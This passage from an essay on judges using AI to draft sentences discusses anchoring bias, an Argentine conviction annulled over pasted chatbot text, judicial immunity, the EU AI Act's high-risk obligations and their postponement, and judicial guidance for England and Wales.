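Having a judge make the final decision is therefore an incomplete safeguard. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) make the same point about models that assist judges in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, arguing that a judge can realistically check only so much. They worry that an AI clerk could introduce ideological bias unnoticed, or that the parties could manipulate it. They propose making the model reason within established legal doctrine, as judges must. This might narrow the range of proposals, but doctrine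 often allows a wide range of sentences, and the number in the draft could still pull the judge's sentence toward it within that range.

A simpler precaution is to have judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the model's. They may still change it, but the record shows how much they changed it, and they can be asked to explain why.

### Court cases and current rules

An Argentine case shows the risk of leaving a judge's reasons to a chatbot. In June 2025, Judge Carlos Richeri, in the province of Chubut, convicted Raúl Payalef of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment contained a line from the chatbot saying that the revised section was "ready to copy and paste". In October 2025, an appeal court in the city of Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge, because it could not tell how much of the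 decision was Richeri's own. The evidence against Payalef may have been sufficient, but the appeal court could not review the verdict without the judge's reasoning.

Annulment helps the defendant only if someone notices that the judge used AI, and suing the judge is unlikely to work. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a US federal court upheld the immunity of a judge accused of doing this. Immunity protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions so that losing parties can't intimidate them. The main remedies left are appeals and judicial discipline.

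The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Proposing a sentence and drafting the legal reasons for it would normally count, while purely administrative tasks such as removing names from judgments do not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. People affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

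These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Since 2 February 2025, a narrower ban has forbidden using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. This could matter for sentences and parole decisions that depend on future risk. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so it is less clear how the rules apply to a judge who privately consults an ordinary chatbot than to a court that buys a sentencing tool.

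Under the judiciary's October 2025 guidance in England and Wales, judges remain personally responsible for everything produced in their name. They must not enter non-public information into a public chatbot. They may use AI for tasks such as summarising text or writing routine emails, but the guidance recommends against using it for legal research and legal analysis. Proposing a sentence and working out the reasons for it both involve legal analysis, so the recommendation applies to both.

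In a 2025 tax tribunal case, Judge Christopher McNall used AI in a way that fits the guidance better. He said he had used it to summarise documents in a dispute over disclosure, had checked the summaries, and had made the decision himself. The guidance did not require him to say so, since judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work.

Judges have few good ways to find out whether a model is safe for anything more ambitious. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) argues for a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the leading models. Courts could use it to run the experiments with altered facts and random proposals on their own closed cases before any draft reached a live one. Defendants still couldn't use it to find out whether a judge had used a model in their case, and Payalef's lawyers could raise the matter only because someone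 forgot to delete a sentence.
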